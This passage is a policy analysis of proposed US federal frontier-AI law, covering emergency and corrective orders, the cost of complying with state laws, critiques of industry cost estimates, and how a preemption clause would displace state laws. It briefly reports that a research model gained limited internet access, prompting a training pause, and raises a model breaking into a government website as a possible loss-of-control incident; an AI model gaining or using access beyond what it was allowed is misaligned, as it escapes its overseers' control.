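Companies have recently paused or delayed work on models over problems far less serious than a catastrophe. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. It had announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning in August. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Anthropic says it has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

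The September pause lasted 11 days, about a quarter of the 45-day maximum for a provisional order. The limit therefore seems long enough for a containment problem of this size, though a flaw in the model itself could take longer to fix. A company can halt its computers quickly if it has prepared to, and bills such as Lieu's would require that preparation. Most of the time goes into finding out what went wrong and making it safe to restart, so an emergency order should leave engineers enough access to do that work, as the one in the example does.

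These were voluntary pauses in development, so they are weak evidence of what it costs to withdraw a product from paying customers. OpenAI also decided when to pause and when its fix was good enough. Section 8 would have let officials order or prolong the pause only if they could link the model's internet access to an imminent catastrophic risk.

### Corrective orders

A corrective order would make a company fix a specific weakness by a specific date while its model stayed in use. The July bill comes close to this only when a large developer skips a safeguard promised in its own safety framework. The bill requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so a court can order the developer to comply. The court can't use this requirement to order a safeguard that the framework never promised.

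Verifiers can recommend new safeguards, but section 5 requires the developer only to describe what it "has taken or intends to take" in response. If a developer chose a cheaper filter than the one its verifier recommended, the Under Secretary could order another assessment, but nothing in section 5 lets the office order the developer to install the stronger filter. The rules on mandatory corrective action that the Under Secretary must write might help, but a developer would challenge any order that rested on such vague authority. Congress could provide the power directly:

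If a licensed verifier finds that a developer's response to a recommended corrective action is inadequate, the Under Secretary may order the developer to complete that action by a stated date. The developer may ask a court to review the order before that date.

If the fine were $1 million a day after the deadline, a filter that cost $50 million a year would be cheaper than refusing to comply for two months. Because the harm is not yet imminent, a judge has time to review the order before it takes effect. Anthropic's draft bill has a similar procedure for blocking a model. Requiring a verifier's finding would also make it harder for an official to target a company for political reasons.

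Banking law has used this approach since 1991. Regulators must place tighter restrictions on a bank as its capital falls, long before it fails. Accountants can calculate a bank's capital, but AI safety has no equivalent measure yet, so the steps for AI developers would have to rely more on expert judgement.

Trahan's November revision, which had no published bill text by late that month, is the obvious place for such a power. Its drafters will need to decide which developers the orders cover. An order that requires a verifier's finding can apply only to very large developers, because only they have to hire a verifier. For smaller developers, Congress could accept a failed CAISI test or a serious incident report in place of the verifier's finding.

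## Deciding whether to displace state law

After settling the federal duties and how officials would enforce them, a drafter still has to decide how much state law to replace. Supporters of a single national rulebook predict that it would save money and speed up AI adoption, while opponents predict that it would remove protections Congress has no plans to replace. These are mostly factual claims, and there is little evidence for either.

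### How many state AI laws there are

In 2025, state lawmakers introduced 1,208 AI bills and enacted 144, up from 634 and 99 the year before, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. Lawmakers in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 bills in the 2026 sessions, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), but fewer seem to be passing. Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts 109 new AI laws in 29 states by 1 July, down from 121 in 39 states at the same point in 2025.

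These totals are a poor guide to the burden on frontier developers. Only about one bill in eight became law in 2025, and many of the laws require nothing of companies that build models. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reports that in 2024, 22 states banned AI-generated child abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual images, 17 passed laws on AI in political advertising, and 16 set up bodies to study AI. Brennen counts 268 state AI laws enacted between January 2025 and July 2026. Over roughly the same period, three states passed comprehensive frontier-safety laws.

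Start-ups that sell AI products have a stronger complaint. Engine, which represents start-ups, points out that a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. Some of those obligations are in tension. Keith reports that Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect to do it. These laws are the best evidence of a patchwork, but the leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would leave nearly all of them in place. The preemption clause in its July text covers only catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

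### What compliance costs

Several widely quoted cost figures come from laws of a different kind:

- ITIF's *50-State Patchwork of Privacy Laws Could Cost $1 Trillion More* (2022) compares 50 separate state privacy laws with a single federal one. Privacy laws affect businesses in almost every industry, while frontier laws affect a handful of companies.
- ACT | The App Association (2025) warns small businesses about a study that put compliance at 17% of the cost of building a regulated AI system. The EU funded that study, which did not examine American state laws.
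- Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, cites a projection that Colorado's 2024 AI Act would cost the state 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output. Colorado replaced the act before its main duties took effect, so nobody can check the projection.

The privacy study estimated that California's privacy law would cost $78 billion a year, with $32 billion of that falling on other states. That part of the study also applies to frontier AI laws. Developers sell the same model nationwide, so one state's law can impose costs on people in other states who had no vote on it.

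There are almost no independent estimates of what frontier developers spend to comply with state laws. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) comes closest. Rinehart asked several language models to read New York's RAISE Act and estimate the hours a frontier company would need to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. The models read the June 2025 text, which required yearly outside audits and banned the release of unreasonably risky models. New York later dropped both provisions.

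Official estimates are not much more reliable. When the Biden administration proposed that AI developers report quarterly to the Commerce Department, it estimated that this would take about 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each. Industry groups called that far too low. Rinehart's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) also cites a federal review of 200 paperwork estimates, in which one was too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

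Even a rough estimate suggests that uniformity would matter much more to the smaller companies within the law's reach. At $395 an hour, the market rate Rinehart uses for some engineers, the highest first-year estimate for New York comes to $1.1 million. If all 50 states passed such a law and a company had to start from scratch for each, its first-year cost would be about $55 million. OpenAI takes in that much in roughly ten hours, but a developer with $500 million in yearly revenue would spend 11% of it.

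These sums leave out delay, which could cost far more than paperwork. If a state rule held back a model that earns $20 million a day for a week, its developer would lose $140 million. The California, New York and Illinois laws do not make developers wait for approval, so they should cause little delay. A state that required its own testing before release could cause costly delays.

### The $600 billion estimate

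The largest figure in the debate comes from CCIA, whose members include big technology companies. Its *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

The smaller part is $39 billion in cheaper contracts. CCIA assumes that preemption would raise AI adoption among professional-services contractors by 20% and that workers who use AI are 15% more productive. It multiplies the two to get a 3% gain, which it applies to $1.3 trillion of federal spending over ten years. The multiplication is valid only if preemption leads 20 more workers in every hundred to use AI. If 30 in a hundred would have used it anyway, a 20% increase adds six, and the saving falls to about $12 billion.

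The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. CCIA starts from a forecast that AI will make the economy 1.5% larger by 2035, which is $659 billion in that year. It assumes that the Treasury collects 17.3% of the gain, or $114 billion, does the same calculation for each year, and adds up the results.

The forecast comes from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, compared an economy with AI to one without it. The comparison does not include state laws. CCIA credits the whole difference to preemption, which amounts to assuming that AI would add nothing to growth before 2036 if states kept their laws. Arnon also made a very preliminary estimate that AI as a whole would cut federal deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years, which is less than the tax gain CCIA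 attributes to preemption alone.

A fairer version would estimate how much preemption would increase AI's contribution. Under CCIA's other assumptions, the result depends almost entirely on that increase.

| How much preemption increases AI's contribution to growth | Extra federal revenue, 2026–2035 |
|---|---|
| No increase | $0 |
| 2% | $11 billion |
| 20%, the figure CCIA uses for contractors' adoption | $94 billion |
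| Preemption accounts for all of it, as CCIA assumes | $561 billion |

No study has measured the number in the first column. In May 2025, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) estimated the savings at up to $269 billion. Six months later, CCIA more than doubled that figure without such a study, mainly by switching to a different forecast of what AI would add to the economy.

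Tax revenue is also hard to predict from growth. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports that Yale Budget Lab researchers found slow AI growth would barely change federal revenue in 2030, while rapid growth would add $216 billion. This wide range supports CCIA's argument in one respect, because if AI turns out to have a very large economic effect, even a small slowdown would be expensive.

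CCIA's reasons for expecting a slowdown are plausible for laws on how businesses use AI. Vendors might delay products while they add features for particular states, and insurers might charge more. But its $600 billion estimate covers preempting all laws that single out AI. Letting OpenAI send one incident report instead of three seems unlikely to make an accounting firm adopt AI sooner, so the estimate should carry almost no weight in judging the FRONTIER Act.

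### How much the frontier laws differ

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have the same scope apart from a few qualifiers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). They use the same compute threshold and apply their heavier duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts universities' academic research.

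The remaining differences are mostly small. New York and Illinois require incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million in New York and Illinois, while California's maximum is $1 million. Only Illinois requires a yearly outside audit.

The three laws don't conflict, and a developer could satisfy them all by writing one framework, hiring one auditor and sending every incident report within 72 hours. Keeping track of the requirements still takes some effort, and even specialists can disagree about the details. For example, CSIS gives the Illinois deadline for incident reports as 15 days, not 72 hours. Three regulators could also interpret the same words differently, such as whether a model that breaks into a government website is a reportable loss of control.

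State bills have become more alike as they moved towards passage. California and New York removed mandatory outside evaluation from their bills before enactment, and none of the newer bills CSIS examined in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan kept the shutdown requirement from California's vetoed SB 1047. Michigan's pending bill, the main outlier, would cover developers that had spent as little as $5 million on computing for one model and $100 million across their models in a year. CSIS expects it may follow the others.

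This convergence weakens both sides' arguments. If the laws are nearly the same, a federal ceiling would save developers little. It would also remove little that exists today, apart from the Illinois audits and some stricter deadlines, because states that copy one another are not experimenting much. The larger loss would be the laws that states might pass later.

Supporters of preemption worry about those future laws. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* warns that a few states could end up setting national standards. California has arguably done so already. Whether that is a problem depends on how good its rules are, and Fu and Phillips-Robins argue that Congress has usually overruled a single outlier state only when its law was flawed and likely to spread. Hayden, in *New IFS Report on State AI Laws*, sees growing agreement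 among the states, not a "dire 'patchwork'". The report comes from the Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage and family life, so the dispute does not follow party lines.

### What states did while Congress waited

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while Congress was debating the ten-year moratorium, and the governor signed it that December. After the Senate rejected the moratorium in July, California and Illinois passed frontier laws, and Connecticut protected whistleblowers at frontier developers. In the first half of 2026, according to Brennen, 14 states with single-party governments, eight Republican and six Democratic, enacted laws on companion chatbots or similar products. Bullock notes that some transparency provisions in the June federal draft copy California's SB 53 almost word for word.

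States have also corrected their own mistakes. Colorado delayed and then replaced its AI Act, and New York amended the RAISE Act within months of its signing. Congress rarely revisits a technology statute that quickly.

On 16 June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states asked Congress to drop the June draft's three-year freeze. A Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican led the effort, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), from Senator Michael Moore's office. The signers argued that the freeze could remove protections against discrimination, privacy violations and training on child abuse material. They also predicted that technology companies would use the clause in court against laws that Congress never meant to override.

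The lawmakers claimed that the draft offered no federal framework to replace state protections. That was largely true of the subjects on their list, except catastrophic risk, which the draft regulated in some detail. The signers make up less than 3% of the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators, and they were defending their own powers. Their letter is better evidence of bipartisan opposition than of harm the freeze would have caused.

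One signer, Utah's Doug Fiefia, argued that fixed rules become outdated, telling a December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI." If AI's software ability kept doubling at the pace METR estimated in May, it would grow about 380-fold in three years. Congress might not keep up, since none of the three panelists expected it to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

State statutes also become outdated, and a federal agency with power to update its rules can sometimes move faster than a legislature. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year. The risk of outdated rules is greatest where the law limits the agency's power to change them, as with a compute threshold that it can raise but not lower, and where states can no longer fill the gap.

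### A good federal law with too much preemption

Bullock thought the June draft's safety provisions would do more harm than good as written, but he praised them because the federal government can do things that states cannot. Illinois, for example, requires audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards" but gives no agency explicit power to define those standards. A federal agency could define them and police the conflicts of interest that arise when companies choose and pay their auditors. Bullock also thinks the government needs to start building expertise now, because it cannot do so in a few days when a crisis comes.

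He objected to the draft because he expected it to override state laws that have little to do with catastrophic risk, including a Texas ban on developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material. He was more worried that it would block laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as the risks became harder to deny. He said a one-for-one trade, in which federal rules replaced state rules on the same frontier-safety subjects, would be "a very reasonable compromise".

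The July bill comes close to that trade, so it addresses much of the objection. But it has no expiry date, so states would lose the power to respond to new catastrophic risks in those areas until Congress acted again.

Supporters of a federal deal can reply that some duty in every state is better than strong duties in three. This argument is more persuasive for verification than for disclosure. Federal licensing could achieve something on verification that no state has, but a framework that a developer publishes in California is already available to everyone, and people in Ohio use the same model. Federal duties would also be less vulnerable to lawsuits claiming that a state had overstepped its authority over companies based elsewhere.

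A floor would add federal duties while keeping the state ones. Over 130 organisations asked for this in June, according to Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress* (2026). The political difficulty is that a floor gives companies much less reason to support the bill. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that major preemption laws tend to pass when advocates of regulation strike a deal with an industry that fears multiplying state rules more than a single federal one. A drafter who accepts a ceiling should therefore treat it as a concession and ask what the federal law provides in return.

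### What happened in other fields

Congress made federal health privacy law a floor, so under the privacy rule that followed the 1996 HIPAA statute, a state law that gives patients stronger protection usually survives. Texas, for example, gives doctors who keep electronic records 15 business days to provide a patient's file, while the federal rule allows 30 days. Hospitals that work in several states have to compare the rules point by point, and many follow the stricter one. Requirements still vary by state, but the health system has operated under this arrangement for more than 20 years.

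Congress moved much closer to a ceiling for medical devices. A 1976 law bars states from adding safety requirements to federal ones, and the Supreme Court has tied its effect to how closely the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines a device. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court let patients sue over a device that had gone through a short review, which took the agency about 20 hours on average. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it blocked most claims over devices that had passed full approval, which took about 1,200 hours. Manufacturers gained one national standard, but patients lost a route to compensation, and judges later dismissed a large group of claims over defibrillator wires that Medtronic had recalled.

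The device cases suggest that federal AI law should displace more state law where federal officials check more. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers would examine the largest developers every six months. Smaller developers would mostly publish their own documents, and the federal government would not judge whether their models were safe enough, so the case for a ceiling is much weaker for them.

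Fu and Phillips-Robins give two other examples that bear on timing. In 1967 Congress overrode state rules on car emissions but let California seek permission to keep stricter ones, and carmakers adapted to two standards. In 2016 Congress replaced Vermont's labelling law for genetically modified food less than a month after it took effect. Congress can therefore sometimes wait until a state passes a bad law and then override it. It may be less able to do so for AI, on which it has failed to agree since 2025.

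Uniformity can also slow an industry down. Fu and Phillips-Robins point to criticism that the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which both regulate national markets, impose heavier burdens than safety requires. Even a company that dislikes three light state laws might prefer them to a single strict regulator.

### What evidence would settle it

The next two years should produce some of the missing evidence. New York delayed enforcement of its law until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Developers could record the hours they spend complying with California's law now and the extra hours New York's law adds. If New York adds only 100 hours, a uniform law would save little work, but 2,000 would make the patchwork burdensome even when the laws look alike. Developers have an interest in a high figure, so the Government Accountability Office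 would be a better body to collect and check the records.

Researchers could also check whether companies release models or features later in states with stricter laws. Business surveys could show whether AI adoption slows after a state passes a law, compared with adoption in similar states that did not pass one. This evidence would begin to fill in the first column of the table above.

The value of stricter state rules is harder to measure. Illinois audits might uncover skipped tests that nobody else noticed, and New York's 72-hour reports might reach officials in time to limit damage. If neither happens over several years, states would have less reason to defend those rules. But a rule that prevents a rare disaster leaves little evidence that it did. Suppose five developers each spend $1.1 million a year on each of the three laws, or $16.5 million in all. The laws would pay for themselves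 if they cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster by 0.165 percentage points, and no study could detect a change that small.

The safety side of the argument will therefore remain partly a matter of judgement, so it makes sense to ask which mistake would be easier to undo. If Congress chooses a floor and state laws diverge badly, companies will have evidence of the cost and a strong incentive to lobby for a ceiling. If it chooses a ceiling and the federal rules prove weak, advocates of change will have no stronger state laws in force to cite. That favours a floor for now, with a fixed date for Congress to review the evidence.

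## Writing the preemption clause

Whether Congress chooses a ceiling or a floor, the preemption clause has to define the subject it covers, identify which companies it relieves of state duties, list the state laws it leaves in force, and set an expiry date if Congress wants one.

The moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the clause exempted laws that made AI easier to build or use. Hung (2026) points out that the moratorium went well beyond overriding state laws that conflicted with federal ones. The 2026 drafts cover much less, but each leaves courts to decide where preemption ends.

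### The June draft's three-year freeze

Section 121 of the Great American AI Act, the June discussion draft, would have barred state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026). Bullock quotes the draft's definition of development, which covers what a developer does before deploying a model, including choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning, and deciding whether the model is safe enough to release.

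The clause protected developers of every AI model, however small. The draft's duties fell mainly on frontier developers, as McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) stresses. A start-up training a small medical model would therefore have been protected from state development rules without taking on the federal ones.

The savings clause spared general laws, common-law claims and rules on the use or deployment of AI, according to the section-by-section summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists product liability, civil rights, copyright and consumer privacy as examples, and describes the three-year limit as a way to make Congress return to the subject.

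The hard part is separating development from deployment. Suppose a state prohibits chatbots from encouraging self-harm. If a company can comply by filtering each answer, the law looks like a rule on deployment. If users keep getting around the filter and only retraining works, the company could argue that the law regulates training. Which category the law falls into could change as filters improve. A state rule against releasing untested models would probably have been preempted, even though release sounds like deployment, because the definition of development included the decision to release.

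None of the companion bills seems to include the freeze. The FRONTIER Act took over the draft's frontier-safety rules, but its preemption clause has no three-year limit. In September Saxena described the freeze as part of the original draft and did not link it to any of the 11 bills drawn from that draft. The draft and the FRONTIER Act are easy to confuse. When Utah's Doug Fiefia criticised a three-year provision at a December panel, Keith attributed it to the "Frontier AI Act". The freeze could return if the sponsors recombine the bills into one.

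### Section 9 of the July bill

Section 9 lists three subjects on which states may not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. In the FRONTIER Act's text, they are:

- **Transparency.** This covers a developer's disclosures about how it manages catastrophic risks and how it tests for them. It also covers disclosures about a model's training or abilities if they relate to those risks.
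- **Outside review.** This covers audits, evaluations and certifications that relate to catastrophic risk, including any approval that a developer must get before it trains or releases a model.
- **Incident reporting.** This covers reports to government bodies about "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and about other events that bear on its potential for catastrophic harm.

The protected group is anyone who builds, designs, codes, produces, trains or owns an AI model, except a company that only deploys one. Section 9 has no expiry date, so only another act of Congress could end it.

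Its savings clause lets states keep or adopt four kinds of law:

1. general laws that do not target AI developers;
2. rules for companies and people who deploy or use AI, provided they put no substantive obligations on developers about training, evaluating or releasing models;
3. protections for minors;
4. rules for a state's own purchase and use of AI.

Section 9 leaves room for some of the strictest laws a state could pass. Suppose a state prohibits the release of any model that lets more than 20% of novices complete a hazardous laboratory task. That rule requires no disclosure, audit or incident report, so it seems to fall outside all three subjects. The ban would be hard to enforce, because the state could not make the developer hand over test results or hire an outside tester. The developer could also argue that the ban obstructs the federal scheme. But if Congress wants to stop states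 from setting safety standards for frontier models, it needs to add those standards to section 9 as a fourth subject.

The incident-reporting subject, by contrast, may be too broad, because its opening words cover any safety incident, not just catastrophic ones. From July 2027, California's SB 243 will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year how often they refer users to crisis services. A company that trains the model behind its own chatbot is a developer under section 9 and could argue that these reports cover safety incidents. The exception for minors would not cover reports about adults. California would reply that it is regulating deployment and that the subject's heading refers to "frontier AI". Replacing "safety or security incidents" with the bill's defined term, "critical safety incidents", would avoid the argument.

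Section 9 also omits the June draft's express protection for common-law claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court treated ordinary negligence duties as state "requirements" for medical devices. Section 9 uses the same word, so a court could read it to preempt negligence suits. The exception for general laws should save those suits, but restoring the June wording would remove the doubt.

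The purchasing exception could matter more than it appears to, because California could use it to refuse to buy AI services from any developer that doesn't publish a safety framework. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a state's refusal to buy from repeat violators of federal labour law, because the state was regulating companies through its purchases. An express exception would make California's refusal easier to defend against a similar challenge.

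### The November floor

Trahan's 19 November outline turns the same clause into a floor, which would preempt weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force, Broadband Breakfast reports. The full text had not been published by the end of November, so it is unclear whether the three subjects, the definition of a developer and the savings clause stay the same. Accounts of the outline mention no expiry date, though a floor needs one less.

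The outline's wording, as reported, also leaves out state laws that match the federal rule. New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports is the same as the July bill's, so it is neither weaker nor more protective. A clause protecting state laws that are "at least as protective" would cover it.

### How courts read express clauses

Judges start with the words that link a preemption clause to its subject. The broadest common phrase is "relating to". In *Shaw v. Delta Air Lines* (1983), the Supreme Court read "relate to" in the federal employee benefits law to cover any state law that refers to a benefit plan or has a connection with one. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), it used the same approach to stop states from applying their general consumer-protection laws to airline fare advertising.

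The Court later narrowed its reading of "relate to," because almost any law relates to benefit plans in some way. In *New York State Conference of Blue Cross & Blue Shield Plans v. Travelers* (1995), it upheld state surcharges on hospital bills that affected benefit plans only indirectly. But the phrase still preempts some state laws. Vermont required health insurers and benefit plans to send claims data to a state database, and in *Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual* (2016) the Court held that Vermont could not apply this requirement to employers' self-funded plans. It reasoned that reporting was central to the federal scheme and that 50 sets of reporting rules would burden the plans. AI developers would make much the same argument against state incident-reporting rules.

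Limiting words can greatly narrow a clause. A federal trucking law overrides state laws related to the prices, routes and services of motor carriers "with respect to the transportation of property". In *Dan's City Used Cars v. Pelkey* (2013), the Court let a customer sue a towing company over the disposal of his car, because the dispute was not about transporting it. Section 9 uses both kinds of wording, covering only obligations on developers "with respect to" the three subjects but using "relate to" in defining them.

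No earlier statute uses the June draft's phrase "specifically regulating". Bullock reads it as narrower than "relating to" but broader than the wording of the federal law on commercial email, which overrides only state laws that expressly regulate the same subject. He expects courts to ask what a state law does in practice, whatever it claims to regulate. *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012) concerned California's ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk. Federal law barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses, and the Supreme Court held that the sales ban worked as such a rule. A state that rewrote a rule on training models as a rule on selling them could lose for the same reason.

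Under *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator* (1947), courts presumed that Congress did not mean to displace states' traditional powers unless that purpose was clear. *Altria Group v. Good* (2008) applied this presumption to express preemption clauses, so courts would normally choose the reading that preempted less when a clause had two plausible readings. But in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Supreme Court said that it applies no such presumption when a statute has an express preemption clause and looks at the plain wording instead. Lower courts disagree about how broadly that rule applies, particularly in injury cases. A drafter should not assume that courts will, or won't, apply the presumption to an ambiguous clause.

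Courts can read savings clauses more broadly or more narrowly than their drafters expect. Federal immigration law stops states from penalising employers of unauthorised workers except through "licensing and similar laws". In *Chamber of Commerce v. Whiting* (2011), the Court allowed Arizona to use that exception to revoke those employers' business licences. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a savings clause protected common-law claims, but the Court still blocked a suit over a missing airbag because it conflicted with a federal rule that gave carmakers a choice of safety devices. Section 9's savings clause limits only section 9, so conflict preemption could still override a state law that the clause lists.

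### Sorting eight state laws

In the table below, "stands" means the clause would leave a law in place. Utah's HB 286 never passed, so its row assumes Utah enacts it after the federal law.

| State law | June freeze | July section 9 | November floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Mostly falls | Framework, model reports and incident reports fall, unless "new" spares existing laws; whistleblower rules stand | Stricter parts stand; 15-day incident deadline gives way |
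| New York RAISE Act | Mostly falls | Frameworks and incident reports fall, with the same doubt about "new" | Stricter parts stand; unclear where it equals the federal rule |
| Illinois SB 315 | Mostly falls | Frameworks, incident reports and yearly audits fall, with the same doubt; whistleblower rules stand | Stricter parts stand; unclear where it equals the federal rule |
| Utah HB 286 (failed) | Safety plan falls; child-protection plan uncertain | Safety plan and incident reports fall; child-protection plan and whistleblower suits stand | Safety plan stands if stricter; 15-day incident deadline gives way |
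| California AB 2013 (training-data summaries) | Falls | Stands | Stands |
| California SB 942 (watermarks on AI content) | Falls in part | Stands | Stands |
| Colorado SB 189 (2026) | Disputed | Stands | Stands |
| Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act (chatbots and children) | Uncertain | Stands | Stands |

The whistleblower entries follow from the wording of section 9. It covers disclosures, audits and reports, so it doesn't reach a ban on firing employees who speak up. So although the July bill dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections, it would leave the stronger ones in California and Illinois in place. HB 286 would have gone beyond a ban on retaliation by letting whistleblowers sue, according to Broadband Breakfast.

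AB 2013 shows how much the clause narrowed between June and July. Trahan's office listed it among the laws the June draft would override, along with part of SB 942, which requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark images, audio and video. Section 9 covers training disclosures only where they relate to catastrophic risk, and the general summary of training data that AB 2013 requires does not. A developer could argue that a summary listing virology papers bears on weapons risk, but that link looks too weak after *Travelers*.

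Colorado's law is in dispute because the two sides read "development" differently. Trahan's office did not list it among the laws that the June draft would override. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have overridden it, along with some of California's privacy rules on automated decisions. He is less sure about child-safety laws such as Idaho's, which regulate chatbot operators but may in practice require changes in training. Under section 9, Idaho's rules for minors would stand because the savings clause names minors.

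Congress could reduce these disputes by naming specific state laws in the statute. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, points to two federal privacy bills that would have overridden some state privacy laws while preserving others, and to the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which narrowly barred states from taxing internet access. Naming SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would remove any doubt about those three. But another state could still pass a copy, so the clause would also need to describe the subject it preempts.

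### What "new" means

The word "new" in section 9 could decide whether the three existing frontier laws survive. It has at least three plausible meanings:

- States may not impose obligations after the federal law passes. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would stand, but no other state could copy them.
- States may not impose obligations beyond the federal ones. They could keep duties that match the FRONTIER Act and would lose any extra ones, whatever the date.
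- States may not impose any obligation on these subjects, and "new" adds nothing.

The sponsors seem to intend the last meaning, because the bill summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as aimed at the three existing laws. The text partly supports this reading, since it bars states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them. But courts try to give every word some effect, and they give little weight to a sponsor's summary that conflicts with the text. The June draft avoided the problem by covering laws that states "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" (quoted in The Daily Signal, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*).

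The choice will matter soon because Fiefia, who wrote HB 286, plans to reintroduce it in the coming session. Suppose Utah enacts it in March 2027, the FRONTIER Act becomes law on 1 July 2027, and Michigan copies Utah's law in 2028. If "new" refers to a law's date, Utah keeps its law and Michigan's is preempted. If it refers to duties beyond the federal ones, both states keep whatever matches the federal law. If the word adds nothing, both lose their requirements for safety plans and incident reports. A clause that might protect only earlier laws also gives states a reason to legislate before Congress acts.

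If New York amended its law in 2028 to cut the deadline for incident reports from 72 hours to 48, a court would have to decide whether the whole reporting duty counted as new or only the 24-hour cut. If the whole duty counted as new, the amendment would cause it to be preempted.

Each meaning has a clear wording. To displace existing laws, Congress could write:

> No State may establish, continue in effect, or enforce a requirement on a covered subject, whether the State adopted it before or after the enactment of this Act.

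The clause could spare existing state laws by covering only requirements that a state "first adopts after the enactment of this Act", with a rule for amendments. To let states enforce only duties that match the federal ones, it could bar requirements "different from, or in addition to" them. Courts have already interpreted similar wording in laws on medical devices and pesticides. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the pesticide law let states enforce duties parallel to the federal ones.

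### Developers with neither state nor federal rules

The federal duties apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, but section 9 protects every AI developer. This could leave some companies with no rules on catastrophic risk.

The efficient developer from the coverage section has spent $11 billion on AI and has never trained a model with more than 7 × 10^25 operations. Existing state laws don't cover it either, because their thresholds also start at 10^26 operations. Suppose that in 2028, after the FRONTIER Act has become law, California lowers its threshold for large developers to 10^25 and requires them to report any theft of model weights. A month later, someone steals the company's weights.

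1. The company has no federal duty to report, because its model is not a frontier model.
2. California's amended law would require a report to the state.
3. Section 9 overrides that requirement. The company is an AI developer, theft of weights is on the list of incidents, and the obligation is new in every sense.
4. The savings clause doesn't help, because the California law targets AI developers and concerns neither minors nor state purchases.

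The company therefore doesn't have to tell any government.

California might still be able to require the same company to publish a safety framework, even if it could not require the company to report the theft. Section 9's transparency subject depends on "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a risk from a frontier developer's frontier model. A model below the threshold therefore cannot pose a catastrophic risk, and a requirement to publish a framework for it would fall outside section 9. The company would reply that section 9 refers to "an AI model", when Congress could have written "a frontier model".

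Some developers above the threshold would fall into the gap no matter how this ambiguity is resolved. The research lab that spent $4 billion and earned $20 million trained a frontier model, so section 9 clearly covers it. But the federal law would not require it to write a framework or hire an auditor, and states could not require either. The gap would also grow if the Under Secretary raised the compute threshold. Moving it to 3 × 10^26 would release a developer at 2 × 10^26 from its federal duties without restoring the states' authority over it.

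Section 9 would also leave a timing gap. It has no effective date of its own, so it would apply from enactment, while large developers would have a year to publish their first federal framework. If the Act became law on 1 July 2027 and displaced SB 53, California could not enforce its framework duty from that day, and the federal duty would not start until 1 July 2028.

One sentence could close all of these gaps:

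> Subsection (b) displaces a State requirement only for a developer and model on which this Act imposes a duty on the same subject, and only once that duty has taken effect.

Some supporters of preemption would object that this exposes small companies to 50 sets of state rules while the largest get one. The gap may be partly deliberate. In June, Trahan's office defended overriding AB 2013 by arguing that open-source developers and start-ups should not have to file transparency reports. Congress could protect them directly by exempting any developer that has spent less than $100 million on AI. States could still regulate the efficient developer and the research lab.

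### Who decides which law is more protective

If a federal floor displaces weaker state laws, someone has to decide which laws are weaker. A 72-hour reporting deadline is clearly stricter than a 15-day one, but other comparisons have no obvious answer. A state rule that requires reports within 24 hours, but only of incidents that injure someone, is faster than the federal rule but covers fewer incidents. A state ban on redactions would give the public more information but might also help attackers.

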